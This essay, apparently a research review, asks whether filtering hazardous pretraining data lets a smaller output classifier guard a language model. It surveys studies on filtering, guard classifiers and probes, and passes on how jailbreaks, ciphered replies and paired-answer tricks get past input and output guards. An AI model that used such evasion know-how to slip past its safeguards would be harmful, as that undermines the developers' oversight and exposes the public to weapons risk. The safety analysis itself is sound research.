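# Whether filtering hazardous pretraining data lets a smaller output classifier guard a language model

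## Filtered models, guard classifiers and the argument that links them

Some of the text used to train large language models concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer who does not want a model to pass on this knowledge has two tools. One is to remove the dangerous text before training, so that the model never learns from it. The other is to add a second model, often a smaller one, that reads the conversation and blocks harmful material. Researchers mostly treat the two as separate layers of protection, but one argument links them. According to this argument, a model that never learned the dangerous material can produce only poor versions of it, which are easy to spot, so the second model can be smaller and cheaper to run.

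A smaller classifier could save a worthwhile amount of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, reported that its blocking classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model they protected.

### How a model learns, and what a filter takes away

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. As it processes a corpus of text, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights hold a good deal of chemistry, law and football, because that knowledge improves the predictions. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions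 and decline some requests, but it leaves most of the stored knowledge intact. This is why a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block, can work.

*Hazard filtering* happens earlier. The developer removes text about a dangerous subject from the corpus and pretrains the *generator*, the language model that answers users, on the rest. The result is a *filtered generator*.

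Most filters remove whole documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness and dropped those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous text but also removes more ordinary chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered in two stages. The first stage kept any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which covered over 90 per cent of the corpus. In the second, a small text classifier separated documents on the dangerous subject from those on general biology. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The paper studied *proxy knowledge*, which is harmless knowledge close to a dangerous field that researchers can test and publish on without spreading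 anything that would help an attacker.

Filtering by document is coarse, though, because a long, useful article can contain one bad paragraph, and a model can learn from fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recalls that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps scattered through English documents, and it therefore labels individual tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the labelled tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each labelled token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the original, but this leaves gaps in the text.

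The filter is itself a classifier, and it has to recognise expert material, since that is what the developer most wants to remove. Chen and colleagues filtered with a classifier from the family that Sharma and colleagues had built to monitor live conversations. Filtering therefore moves most of the work of recognising expert text from the guard to the data-preparation stage, where it happens once, on documents that hardly anyone wrote to evade a filter.

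### Guards, scores and thresholds

A *guard classifier*, or *guard*, is a separate model or small component that scores text as harmful or harmless and can block it. Sharma and colleagues used an *input guard* and an *output guard* with their generator. The input guard checks the user's request and any accompanying documents. It also checks for requests that the generator reply in a private code, because the output guard could not interpret the reply. The output guard checks only the generator's text. After each token, it estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a set level.

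In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past separate input and output guards by drawing out answers that look harmless without the request. They replaced the two guards with a single *exchange guard*, which checks the output together with the input that produced it.

The same team also used *activation probes*. A generator produces long lists of internal numbers, its activations, at every token it handles, and a probe is a very small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. In its simplest form it computes

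*p* = σ(*w* · *ψ* + *b*)

where *ψ* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The generator has already worked out *ψ* in the course of answering, so the probe adds almost no cost.

Each of these guards outputs a *score* between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and the operator chooses a *threshold* above which the system intervenes. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the guard lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.

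Suppose, as an invented example, that a guard scores 100 harmful answers and 10,000 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5 it blocks 95 of the harmful answers and 200 of the harmless ones, for a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. The operator thinks 200 wrong refusals are too many and raises the threshold to 0.8. The same guard now blocks only 20 harmless answers (0.2 per cent), but it lets through 20 harmful ones instead of 5. To lower both rates at once, the operator needs a guard whose scores separate the two kinds of answer better, which usually takes a larger guard or more training data.

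Real systems face this trade-off too. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues, with thresholds set to prioritise protection, refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Their later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This improvement came partly from new thresholds, but the team had also added a wider range of harmless examples to the training data.

### The argument in five steps

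The argument depends on the difference between *sophisticated* hazardous content, which is accurate, specific text that would help someone cause harm, and *crude* hazardous content, which is vague, wrong or widely known. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gains significantly only from a model whose answers are reliable, cover the great majority of the questions that come up, and give correct detail beyond general knowledge.

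With those terms in place, the steps are these.

1. Filtering removes sophisticated hazardous knowledge from the generator. The experiments that bear on this come under *What a filtered model writes when asked for hazardous content*.
2. A generator cannot write what it does not know. The same section covers answers from memory, and *How fine-tuning and supplied documents bring sophisticated output back* covers knowledge that reaches the generator after pretraining.
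3. So only crude hazardous output remains. This has no support of its own and stands or falls with steps 1 and 2.
4. Crude output is easier to recognise than sophisticated output. The evidence comes under *What an output classifier has to tell apart*.
5. So a smaller guard suffices. *Guards that read the generator's own activations* deals with how small a guard can already be, *Why input guards still have to understand skilled requests* with the guards that the conclusion leaves out, and *Whether a smaller output guard is worth its risk* with the money and the danger.

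The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. A direct test would try guards of several sizes on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same generator, but no published study appears to have done this. The claim is that filtering separates the guard's scores for harmful and harmless text by at least as much as shrinking the guard brings them together. Filtering might instead bring the scores closer, because a vague, half-right paragraph on a dangerous subject could look more like a school textbook than an expert's protocol does, making it harder for the guard to catch.

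Step 4 concerns recognising crude output. A separate claim, easily confused with it, is that crude output does less harm when it gets through. That claim is plausible and might justify a smaller guard on its own, but it needs different evidence. A miss rate counts items without weighing how harmful each one is, so a guard behind a filtered generator could miss more and still leave the public no worse off.

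Step 5 can also apply only to a guard that reads output, because filtering changes what the generator writes but not the skill of the person typing. And it holds only for the subject that the developer filtered. If the same guard also has to catch, say, help with cyberattacks, and the generator has kept its knowledge of computer security, the generator can still write expert text on that subject and the guard has to be large enough to classify it.

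### Who is in a position to run a guard

All five steps assume that users reach the model through an API (application programming interface). The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so users cannot remove a guard placed between them and the model. The size of the guard does not matter for a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run without a guard. Anyone who downloads it can also train it further on material they choose, which is called *fine-tuning*, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

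Yet filtering has found its most committed advocates in work on open weights, and with good reason, because there is no guard to rely on and the defence depends mostly on what the weights contain. O'Brien and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, designed their study around open models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, in which the company describes filtering the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien, the study's lead author, does not think filtering is enough even for open models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien warned that attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model on the relevant data or supply it in the prompt, and worried that companies were treating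 filtering as a robust solution.

A developer who serves a model through an API can use both filtering and guard classifiers. Rathi and Radford describe classifiers on inputs, outputs and internal activations as an additional option for developers who don't release their weights, but note that low-effort jailbreaks defeat these too. O'Brien and colleagues give a similar reason for filtering models behind an API: input guards reduce the number of successful attacks but are unlikely to stop every one, so it helps if the model has little hazardous knowledge to reveal when an attack succeeds. On this reasoning, filtering is a backup for when the guard fails. A developer who instead relies on filtering to justify a smaller, weaker guard lowers costs but may be no safer than before.

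### Who has come near the argument

Nobody seems to have published step 5 outright, but EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which accompanied the paper of the same name, states step 2 clearly. It starts from the intuition that a jailbreak gains an attacker little when the model has no dangerous knowledge, and gives the example of a model that never refuses questions about bombs but doesn't know how to make one. It then argues for filtering as the first step in making open models safe, and barely discusses guards.

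Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research with the company AE Studio, argues that controlling what a model knows would be more robust than using classifiers, which protect against dangerous outputs but leave the knowledge in the model. It also calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, and a developer who wants a second version for a vetted laboratory must pretrain again. The researchers instead steer each dangerous subject into a removable part of the network during training. In early tests, deleting that part worked about as well as filtering. If that holds up, the five steps would apply equally to a model with the part deleted. Anthropic notes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly, a difficulty for both methods that bears directly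 on step 1.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to denying a link between filter and guard. In their survey of related work, they call filtering and unlearning (attempts to erase knowledge after training) "orthogonal" to their own method, meaning that they work along a different line, and add that filtering is less flexible. The point about flexibility is sound, because they define harmful and harmless content in a written list of rules. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and retrain the guard, whereas a filtered generator would need a new pretraining run. But if filter and guard were independent, as "orthogonal" could imply, filtering would add protection without making the guard's task any easier, and the argument for a smaller guard would fail. Sharma and colleagues offer no evidence on whether the two interact. They devote three sentences to the subject and ran no experiment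 with a filtered generator.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two guard systems that protected different Claude models. They judged that this difference hardly affected the result, because earlier work had shown that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the guard's. This is only weak evidence against the idea that changing the generator lets one relax the guard, because the two models were not filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. The large savings that Cunningham and colleagues achieved came from the design of the guards, not from any gaps in the generator's knowledge.

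O'Brien and colleagues call for defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers with different weaknesses. They had found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, and that circuit breaking helped with this problem. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it meets a dangerous subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also recommends layers, such as a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors, and it lists the removal of harmful training data among the available techniques. Both documents argue for further layers because the existing ones fail, but neither calculates how much smaller one layer could be when another is present.

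## What a filtered model writes when asked for hazardous content

Steps 1 to 3 of the argument imply that a filtered model asked for hazardous content will not write anything expert. Researchers have mostly tested this by scoring filtered models on exam questions, which measures what a model has learned. But an output classifier judges the text a model writes, and the only published sample of filtered models writing freely about the subject removed from their training data appears to concern medicine.

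### Exam scores after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained a family of models with 6.9 billion weights each, identical apart from the filter. Every model processed 550 billion tokens, with a larger share of scientific papers and worked instructions in the last 50 billion. The team had a language model extract technical terms from some 15,000 papers on the target subject, which produced a keyword list of 6,178 terms. The strong filter dropped every document that the list flagged. The weak filter did the same for the main corpus, but for the last 50 billion tokens it sent flagged documents to the small classifier, which reinstated nearly half of them. Neither filter was precise. Even the weak one removed a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament, presumably because the article mentioned the pandemic that cancelled it.

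The exam was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 expert-written, four-option questions about proxy knowledge in biology. Language models can often guess the answer from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. The robust version keeps 868 of the multiple-choice questions. The cloze version uses 1,076 questions and shows the model only the question, without the options. The model's choice is whichever of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, adjusted for length. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25 per cent on either version.

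| Filter | Documents removed, main corpus | Documents removed, final phase | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering lowered the cloze scores to chance, while the robust multiple-choice scores stayed nine or ten points above chance. General knowledge scores hardly changed. The differences between the two filters mean little, because with 868 questions the sampling error on each score is about 1.6 points, and the same models score up to a point higher or lower elsewhere in the paper.

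The gap between the two versions matters for step 1, because the multiple-choice scores alone would suggest that much of the knowledge survived. O'Brien and colleagues attribute most of the gap to exam technique. In multiple choice, the model can compare all four options and spot badly written wrong ones. On the full exam, always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent, and three larger models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50 and 55 per cent. The robust version leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, but it keeps those that only one or two got right, so some such clues probably remain. In the cloze version, the model doesn't see the options together, so it has to give the right answer a high probability without comparing it with the others.

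Other results in the paper fit this account. The researchers gave one filtered and one unfiltered model almost 100,000 multiple-choice practice questions, and both gained about two points, so the filtered model had not fallen behind merely because the filter had removed its practice material. They also trained filtered models on deliberately falsified biology documents, expecting scores to drop further, but the scores often rose. False documents could hardly have taught the models true facts, so the team suspects that biological-sounding text made them better at exploiting the exam.

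Part of the gap may come from reasoning. A filtered model keeps its ordinary biology knowledge and could use it to rule out answer options that contradict it. This would be more worrying than test-taking tricks because it is a real ability that a user could draw on, but the exam cannot distinguish between the two.

The fall to chance was also small. The unfiltered model began only 11 points above guessing on the cloze version, because the team stopped training once it passed 50 per cent on the full exam. Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model of similar size with far more training, scores 46 per cent on the cloze version and 65 per cent on the robust one, so a filter has more to remove from a model like that.

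On step 2, the team tried to elicit the missing answers with prompts, using sixteen worked examples in one attack and automatically optimised text in another. The filtered models held up well, especially on the cloze version. Circuit breaking did better than filtering against the worked examples but worse against the optimised text. This is decent evidence that jailbreaking a filtered model gains an attacker little when the model answers *closed-book*, using only what it has learned.

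### How 2.9 points became 33 per cent

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the exam that includes WMDP-Bio. At the model size they call medium, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which they describe as a 33 per cent relative reduction.

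The figure comes from measuring both scores from the guessing level of 25 per cent:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about 33 per cent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Without subtracting the score expected from guessing, the loss would be 2.9 points out of 33.7, or under 9 per cent. Subtracting it is fairer, because a model with none of this knowledge would still score 25 per cent. But this method divides one small number by another, so small errors change the result a lot. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points. With both scores at the edges of their margins, the reduction could be as low as about 25 per cent or as high as about 41 per cent.

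One simplified way to interpret the percentages is to assume that a generator either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options. A generator with an accuracy of *a* per cent then knows (*a* − 25) / 75 of the answers. On this assumption, the unfiltered model knew only about 12 answers in 100, and the filtered model still knew about 8.

Applying the same subtraction to the scores from O'Brien and colleagues gives their strong filter a reduction of 42 per cent on robust multiple choice and 100 per cent on cloze. Since the two figures describe the same model, a reduction is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used. Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiple choice, which is easier for a filtered model, so their 33 per cent may understate the loss of knowledge. That figure is also for only one of the filter settings they tried. When they added a second check by a larger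 model to the filter, the filtered generator scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one.

The safest reading of the two experiments is that filtering by document removes a substantial part of the proxy knowledge a small model would otherwise have. Step 1 of the guard argument requires filtering to remove nearly all the sophisticated part of that knowledge, and neither exam was designed to test whether it does.

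### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine and tried to keep biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on unfiltered data, data filtered by document, or data filtered by token. For token filtering, they either masked the loss on the filtered tokens or removed them. Their best-known result is a "7000× compute slowdown" for the largest model under token removal, compared with about 30× for document filtering.

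To calculate the slowdown, Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's *loss* on medical articles, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. They then used their series of unfiltered models to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by that estimate. At a slowdown of 30×, the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation.

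The effect of filtering can also be expressed as a reduction in model size. In this type of training, the amount of data grows in step with the model, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, a 1.8-billion-weight model with document filtering performs about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model of about 330 million weights. The 7000× figure corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million weights, which is well below the smallest in the series, so it seems to rely on extrapolation. The ranking of the methods is more certain, since token removal beat document filtering at every size. Both filters worked better as models grew. When filtering began only after 40 per cent of training, its effect shrank about tenfold.

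On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Results outside medicine and biology did not get worse, but token filtering slightly lowered results in biology.

Rathi and Radford then tested the text that the largest models write, which is the evidence the guard argument most depends on. They gave each model some chat training, asked it common health questions from the public, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answers with three yes-or-no questions.

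- *Relevance*: does the response attempt to address the question at all?
- *Coherence*: is the language fluent English? The answer need not make logical sense.
- *Correctness*: is the response factually correct taken by itself? It need not answer the question.

Under these definitions, a grammatical but nonsensical answer can count as coherent, and a true but off-topic answer can count as correct.

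Rathi and Radford give conflicting figures for how much token filtering degraded the models' answers. In the main text, they write that the answers were 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct than the baseline. In the caption of the figure that plots the same results, they put the drop at 3 times for relevance and coherence and "up to" 20 times for correctness. The twentyfold figure may describe only the worse of the two token methods, though they don't say so. A reasonable summary is a three- to fourfold drop in coherence and relevance and a ten- to twentyfold drop in correctness. Document filtering did less damage on all three measures. On general questions, the models did about as well as before, in a comparison that used a single training run of each.

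Correctness therefore fell several times further than fluency. This supports steps 1 and 2, because the model lost more of its knowledge of the subject than of its ability to write about it. It gives less support to step 4, because a guard still has to handle any fluent text the model writes.

### Incoherent, false or partly right

The paper prints all four large models' answers to five questions picked at random. Twenty answers are too few for statistics, but they show the kind of text filtered models write, which falls roughly into three types.

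Some of the output is incoherent. A model trained with token removal answered a question about a food-borne illness with a paragraph that kept returning to cell division until it reached the length limit. A model trained with loss masking wrote that "the most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer".

Other answers are fluent but false. A model trained with document filtering described diabetic retinopathy, a common eye disease in people with diabetes, as a rare genetic condition of the pancreas. A model trained with loss masking called a blood clot in an artery an infection of the heart and liver. Both answers read like a health leaflet, and a reader without medical knowledge would have no reason to doubt them.

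The document-filtered model's other answers were partly right. Its answer on treating an arterial clot included blood thinners, which doctors do prescribe, but also recommended physical therapy and gave blood-pressure monitoring as an example of it. Its answer on lung cancer divided the disease into "lung cancer, lung cancer, and lung cancer", then correctly listed chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments.

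The kinds of answer differed by filtering method. By this rough sorting, three of the document-filtered model's five answers were partly right and two were fluent but false, while almost all the loops and garbled text came from the token-filtered models. An output classifier will probably receive fluent errors and partly right answers much more often than gibberish if its generator was filtered by document, as most filtered models are.

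Only some of this output counts as crude hazardous content. Incoherent text on a dangerous subject is barely hazardous, and the only harm if a guard lets it through is some embarrassment for the developer. Fluent false text is crude by definition. Partly right text is crude if the right parts are common knowledge, such as the use of chemotherapy for cancer, but it contains something sophisticated if one of them is a specific detail that is hard to find elsewhere.

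A marking scheme that O'Brien and colleagues used in a side experiment on jailbreaks would help here. It records whether the model refused, then rates the answer's correctness and specificity separately from 1 to 5. Answers count as sophisticated only if they score highly on both, and as crude if they score highly on just one. But the scheme marks each answer as a whole, so a page of mistakes with one accurate detail could earn low marks and still help someone who already knows enough to spot the mistakes.

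Whether a guard should block fluent false instructions is a policy question, and the answer changes how much knowledge the guard needs. The argument for letting them through is that they don't work, so someone who follows them wastes time and materials. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to exploit a similar effect when they tried training on falsified documents. But blocking them also widens the range of text the guard must stop, and no sharp line separates wrong answers about dangerous biology from wrong answers about ordinary biology.

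The case for blocking false instructions seems stronger, because those involving dangerous materials can still injure the person who tries them, or a neighbour. More importantly, a guard that passes false instructions and stops true ones must be able to tell them apart, which takes the expertise it was supposed to do without. The medical examples suggest how hard this would be, because the false answers share their vocabulary and tone with the true ones. A small guard could more plausibly learn to stop any confident, specific instructions on the subject without judging whether they would work. Under that rule, filtering the generator reduces dangerous leaks, but the guard may have to recognise and block almost as much text.

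A filtered generator might also refuse, leaving the output classifier nothing to catch. But filtering alone does not produce refusals, because it removes knowledge and leaves the model's tendency to comply in place. O'Brien and colleagues use this distinction to explain why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for toxicity. They tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and easier to jailbreak with worked examples. Hostility requires no rare facts, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Filtering can therefore let a smaller classifier guard a model only against harms that depend on precise knowledge.

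Refusal has to come from later training, and the filtering method affects how well a model learns it. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused held-out health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of general questions. The document-filtered model learned the rule badly and refused general questions almost as often as health questions. They attribute the difference to the token-filtered model only having to recognize words it never learned to predict. If that carries over to weapons subjects, a generator filtered by token would send the output guard many short refusals and few confident errors, and would help the guard more than one filtered by document.

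### Small models, substitute subjects and permitted science

All of this evidence comes from substitutes for hazardous knowledge. WMDP-Bio tests only proxy knowledge, and medicine is a much larger and more public subject than any weapons field, with far more text for a filter to miss. A narrow field might be easier to remove, but it might also be easier to relearn from a few stray documents. Recalling facts is only part of being useful to an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions don't test other abilities that could matter, such as using tools or interpreting images. They did not train their models to follow instructions as a chatbot does, so there are no free-form answers on proxy biology to compare with the medical ones.

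Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, but they tested no model above 1.8 billion parameters and warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

A filtered model might also work the answer out. The filters leave most of biology and chemistry in place, because developers want to sell a model that is good at them. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept natural science scores steady. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine, so it will miss some passages that improve the model's medical ability. Step 2 is the claim that a generator cannot write what it does not know. This is nearly true by definition for a model that mostly recalls, but a model that can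 reason at length from textbook science can also write what it works out. None of these experiments tested such a model on the subject filtered from its training data.

Rathi and Radford see an advantage for guards even there. A capable filtered model would have to reason about the dangerous task step by step before answering, and they expect that reasoning to give classifiers considerable extra evidence about what the user wants, which would make jailbreaks harder. They did not test this conjecture, and it supports a smaller guard for a different reason than the five steps do. The guard would benefit from having more text to read, even if the final answer is expert. But it would have to read the reasoning as well as the answer and follow it well enough to see where it leads, so it is far from clear that such a guard could be small.

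### What developers disclose about their own filtering

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories include basic data filtering among their safety measures. They cite documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) for GPT-4o and for o3 and o4-mini. O'Brien and colleagues list similar statements from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in 2025, and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged success. In their blog post for EleutherAI, they make the same criticism, citing the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as an example. They suspect that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits keep companies quiet about their pretraining data.

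These surveys date from August 2025 and February 2026, and a later system card may contain more evidence. In the evidence up to then, the only measured effect from a frontier developer was the drop from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported for a research model whose exact size they did not give. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether any model now on sale has lost enough expert knowledge to satisfy step 1. The developer may have internal tests that answer this, and could settle much of the question by publishing exam scores and writing samples from a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

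## What an output classifier has to tell apart

If a developer published such scores and samples, and they showed that its filtered generator had lost nearly all expert knowledge of the dangerous subject, steps 1 to 3 would hold. It would still have to be true that crude output is easier to recognise (step 4) and that a smaller guard is therefore enough (step 5). Both depend on what else the generator writes, because a guard that stops every dangerous answer is no use if it also stops a large share of the harmless ones.

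### Four classes of answer

For an output guard, a generator's answers fall into four classes. *Everyday harmless* text is most of what people ask for, such as recipes, emails and homework. *Expert harmless* text is accurate, specialised and permitted, such as a worked problem in graduate chemistry. The other two classes are *crude hazardous* and *sophisticated hazardous* text.

Everyday harmless text is easy to tell from sophisticated hazardous text, because the two share little vocabulary. Expert harmless text is much harder to tell from it, because both are full of technical terms and exact quantities. The difference may lie only in which substance a procedure concerns or what the product is for, and a reader needs some knowledge of the field to see it. Both kinds of mistake are also serious here, since a miss gives an attacker usable instructions and a false alarm leaves a working scientist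 without an answer.

Whether a classifier should block crude hazardous text depends on the operator's rules. Sharma and colleagues published the rules they used to train guards against chemical weapons. The harmless list includes "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", while the harmful list covers any conversation about making or acquiring certain controlled chemicals, whether or not the information is correct. Under these rules, a classifier should allow a vague answer but block a confident, detailed and wrong one, even though both come from a generator that lacks knowledge of the subject.

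### When the sophisticated class is empty

To see how the classes affect the choice of threshold, suppose an unfiltered generator writes 100,000 answers and one guard scores them all.

| Class of answer | Answers | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harmless | 98,000 | 98 | 10 |
| Expert harmless | 1,900 | 380 | 95 |
| Crude hazardous | 60 | 30 | 9 |
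| Sophisticated hazardous | 40 | 38 | 28 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard wrongly refuses 478 harmless answers. Harmless expert text makes up under 2 per cent of the traffic but about 80 per cent of these refusals. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut wrong refusals to 105, but the guard would then miss 12 sophisticated hazardous answers instead of 2.

Suppose filtering the generator's pretraining data works perfectly, so the 40 sophisticated answers become crude ones and the crude class grows to 100. If the operator's rules allow crude answers, the guard has nothing left to catch. The operator can raise the threshold without missing anything, or switch the guard off for this subject. The output guard is then unnecessary, which is a stronger conclusion than that it can be smaller.

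The same guard catches only 50 of the 100 crude answers at a threshold of 0.5 and 15 at 0.8. If the rules require it to stop crude text, the operator would have to lower the threshold, and the guard would then refuse more harmless expert text. This result comes from my assumption in the table that the guard gives crude text lower scores than sophisticated text.

 A guard trained on rules that count vague text as harmless would probably do that, but step 4 claims the opposite.

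The operator could retrain the guard with crude text labelled as harmful. The guard might then distinguish such vague text fairly well from a worked graduate problem, but less well from a school textbook. The harmless answers hardest to tell from harmful ones would be everyday answers instead of expert ones, and the example has about fifty times as many everyday answers. If the guard wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of everyday answers, it would refuse 980 of them, about twice as many harmless answers as before.

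If the generator never writes expert text on the dangerous subject, a retrained guard can also learn to treat expertise as a sign that an answer is safe. That would remove most of the wrong refusals, but if the filter had missed some hazardous data, the guard would pass expert answers on the dangerous subject, which are the ones it most needs to block.

Filtering does help a guard in one way that doesn't depend on step 4. A small guard could block everything on the dangerous subject, whichever generator it protects. This would deprive legitimate specialists of good answers from an unfiltered generator, but most of a filtered generator's answers on the subject would be poor anyway, so blocking them all is more acceptable. This benefit, too, is limited to the filtered subject.

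### What a smaller guard loses

Sharma and colleagues trained guards from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of training data. At a fixed false-positive rate, larger guards consistently caught more jailbreak attempts. Larger input guards also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack absent from their training data.

This is good evidence that shrinking a guard normally reduces protection, but it doesn't show how much protection is lost when the generator's pretraining data has been filtered. For step 5 to hold, the loss would have to be much smaller on that generator's output.

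Guards improved with more training data and more varied rewordings of it, as well as with size. Sharma and colleagues built their prototype guards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later ones from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. After changes to the rules, training data and training settings, the smaller guards were as robust as the prototype and refused fewer harmless requests. An operator may therefore be able to shrink a guard without changing the generator, and a study of filtering would have to rule out such changes to the guard as the reason a smaller one was enough.

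Training on harmless text helped the guards catch harmful text. When the team added examples generated from the list of harmless topics, robustness rose by over 40 per cent. They suggest that these examples help the guard recognise the kind of harmless query they use to set thresholds. Separately, they removed one group of examples at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text on other subjects. Each removal made the guards less effective, and the output guard declined most.

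On chemistry questions, the guards' false-positive rate was 1.50 per cent for MMLU, an exam of general academic knowledge, and 26.05 per cent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues explain that classifying complex technical text often takes an understanding of the field that the guard may not have. They do not split these percentages between the input and output guards, so some of the flags may have been triggered by the question rather than the answer.

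GPQA is an extreme case, since few users ask questions that hard. Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The generator refused 3.6 per cent, and the guards blocked a further 3.4 per cent. On general traffic, the guards had added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The thresholds may explain part of this gap. The team chose the ones that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on wrong refusals, but they set those limits on general chat and on harmless prompts that look harmful, and none was specifically for expert science.

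Larger guards generally produced fewer false positives on both chemistry exams. The team compared them with robustness fixed at 20 per cent, far below the 95 per cent of held-out jailbreaks that the complete system blocked, so the trend might differ at a stricter setting. They still took it as a sign that the high false-positive rate on GPQA reflects a lack of ability that a larger guard can make up.

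This is a problem for step 5. A filtered generator is usually still good at chemistry, so it produces as many harmless expert answers as before. A smaller guard will wrongly refuse more of them than a larger one unless the operator raises the threshold, which is safe only if the filter has stopped the generator from producing sophisticated hazardous answers.

### Do worse answers look more suspicious?

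The closest thing to direct evidence for step 4 is in an appendix to the same paper. Sharma and colleagues tested their guards on a held-out set of jailbreaks that used methods missing from the training data. They expected lower scores, but the output guards did better on this set than on the familiar attacks.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the set was unfamiliar only to the input guard. The set's prompts used new tricks, but the answers need not have differed from those the output guard had trained on. The second is that the set contained more jailbreaks that damaged the generator's ability to write reasonable-looking answers. The team hypothesises that these weaker answers "appear more suspicious to the output classifier" and are easier to detect.

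This hypothesis is a small-scale version of step 4, but there is little evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish the two explanations, and the first could account for some or all of the result.

More importantly, jailbreaks caused the damage in these answers, and filtering damages answers differently. A generator answering in a cipher or an unfamiliar style still has the knowledge but expresses it badly, so its answer can be odd in form and still contain dangerous content. The team had also discarded any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so even the weaker answers in the set were responses to attacks that could work. A filtered generator can write fluently but lacks some of the knowledge, and the fluent errors in the medical samples look much less strange than a garbled reply.

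Guards may also learn to flag text just because it is odd. As a baseline, Sharma and colleagues prompted an ordinary language model to act as an output guard and to flag any completely unintelligible response. If their trained guards learned to do something similar, they would catch broken answers without recognising anything crude about the content. This would help against a token-filtered generator that produces repetitive text and gibberish, but those answers are the least dangerous.

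### Recognising a subject and judging danger

Small classifiers can be very good at recognising what a text is about. Researchers usually report their accuracy as an F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that the classifier was right to flag, with *recall*, the share of target items that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Recall is simply 100 per cent minus the miss rate.

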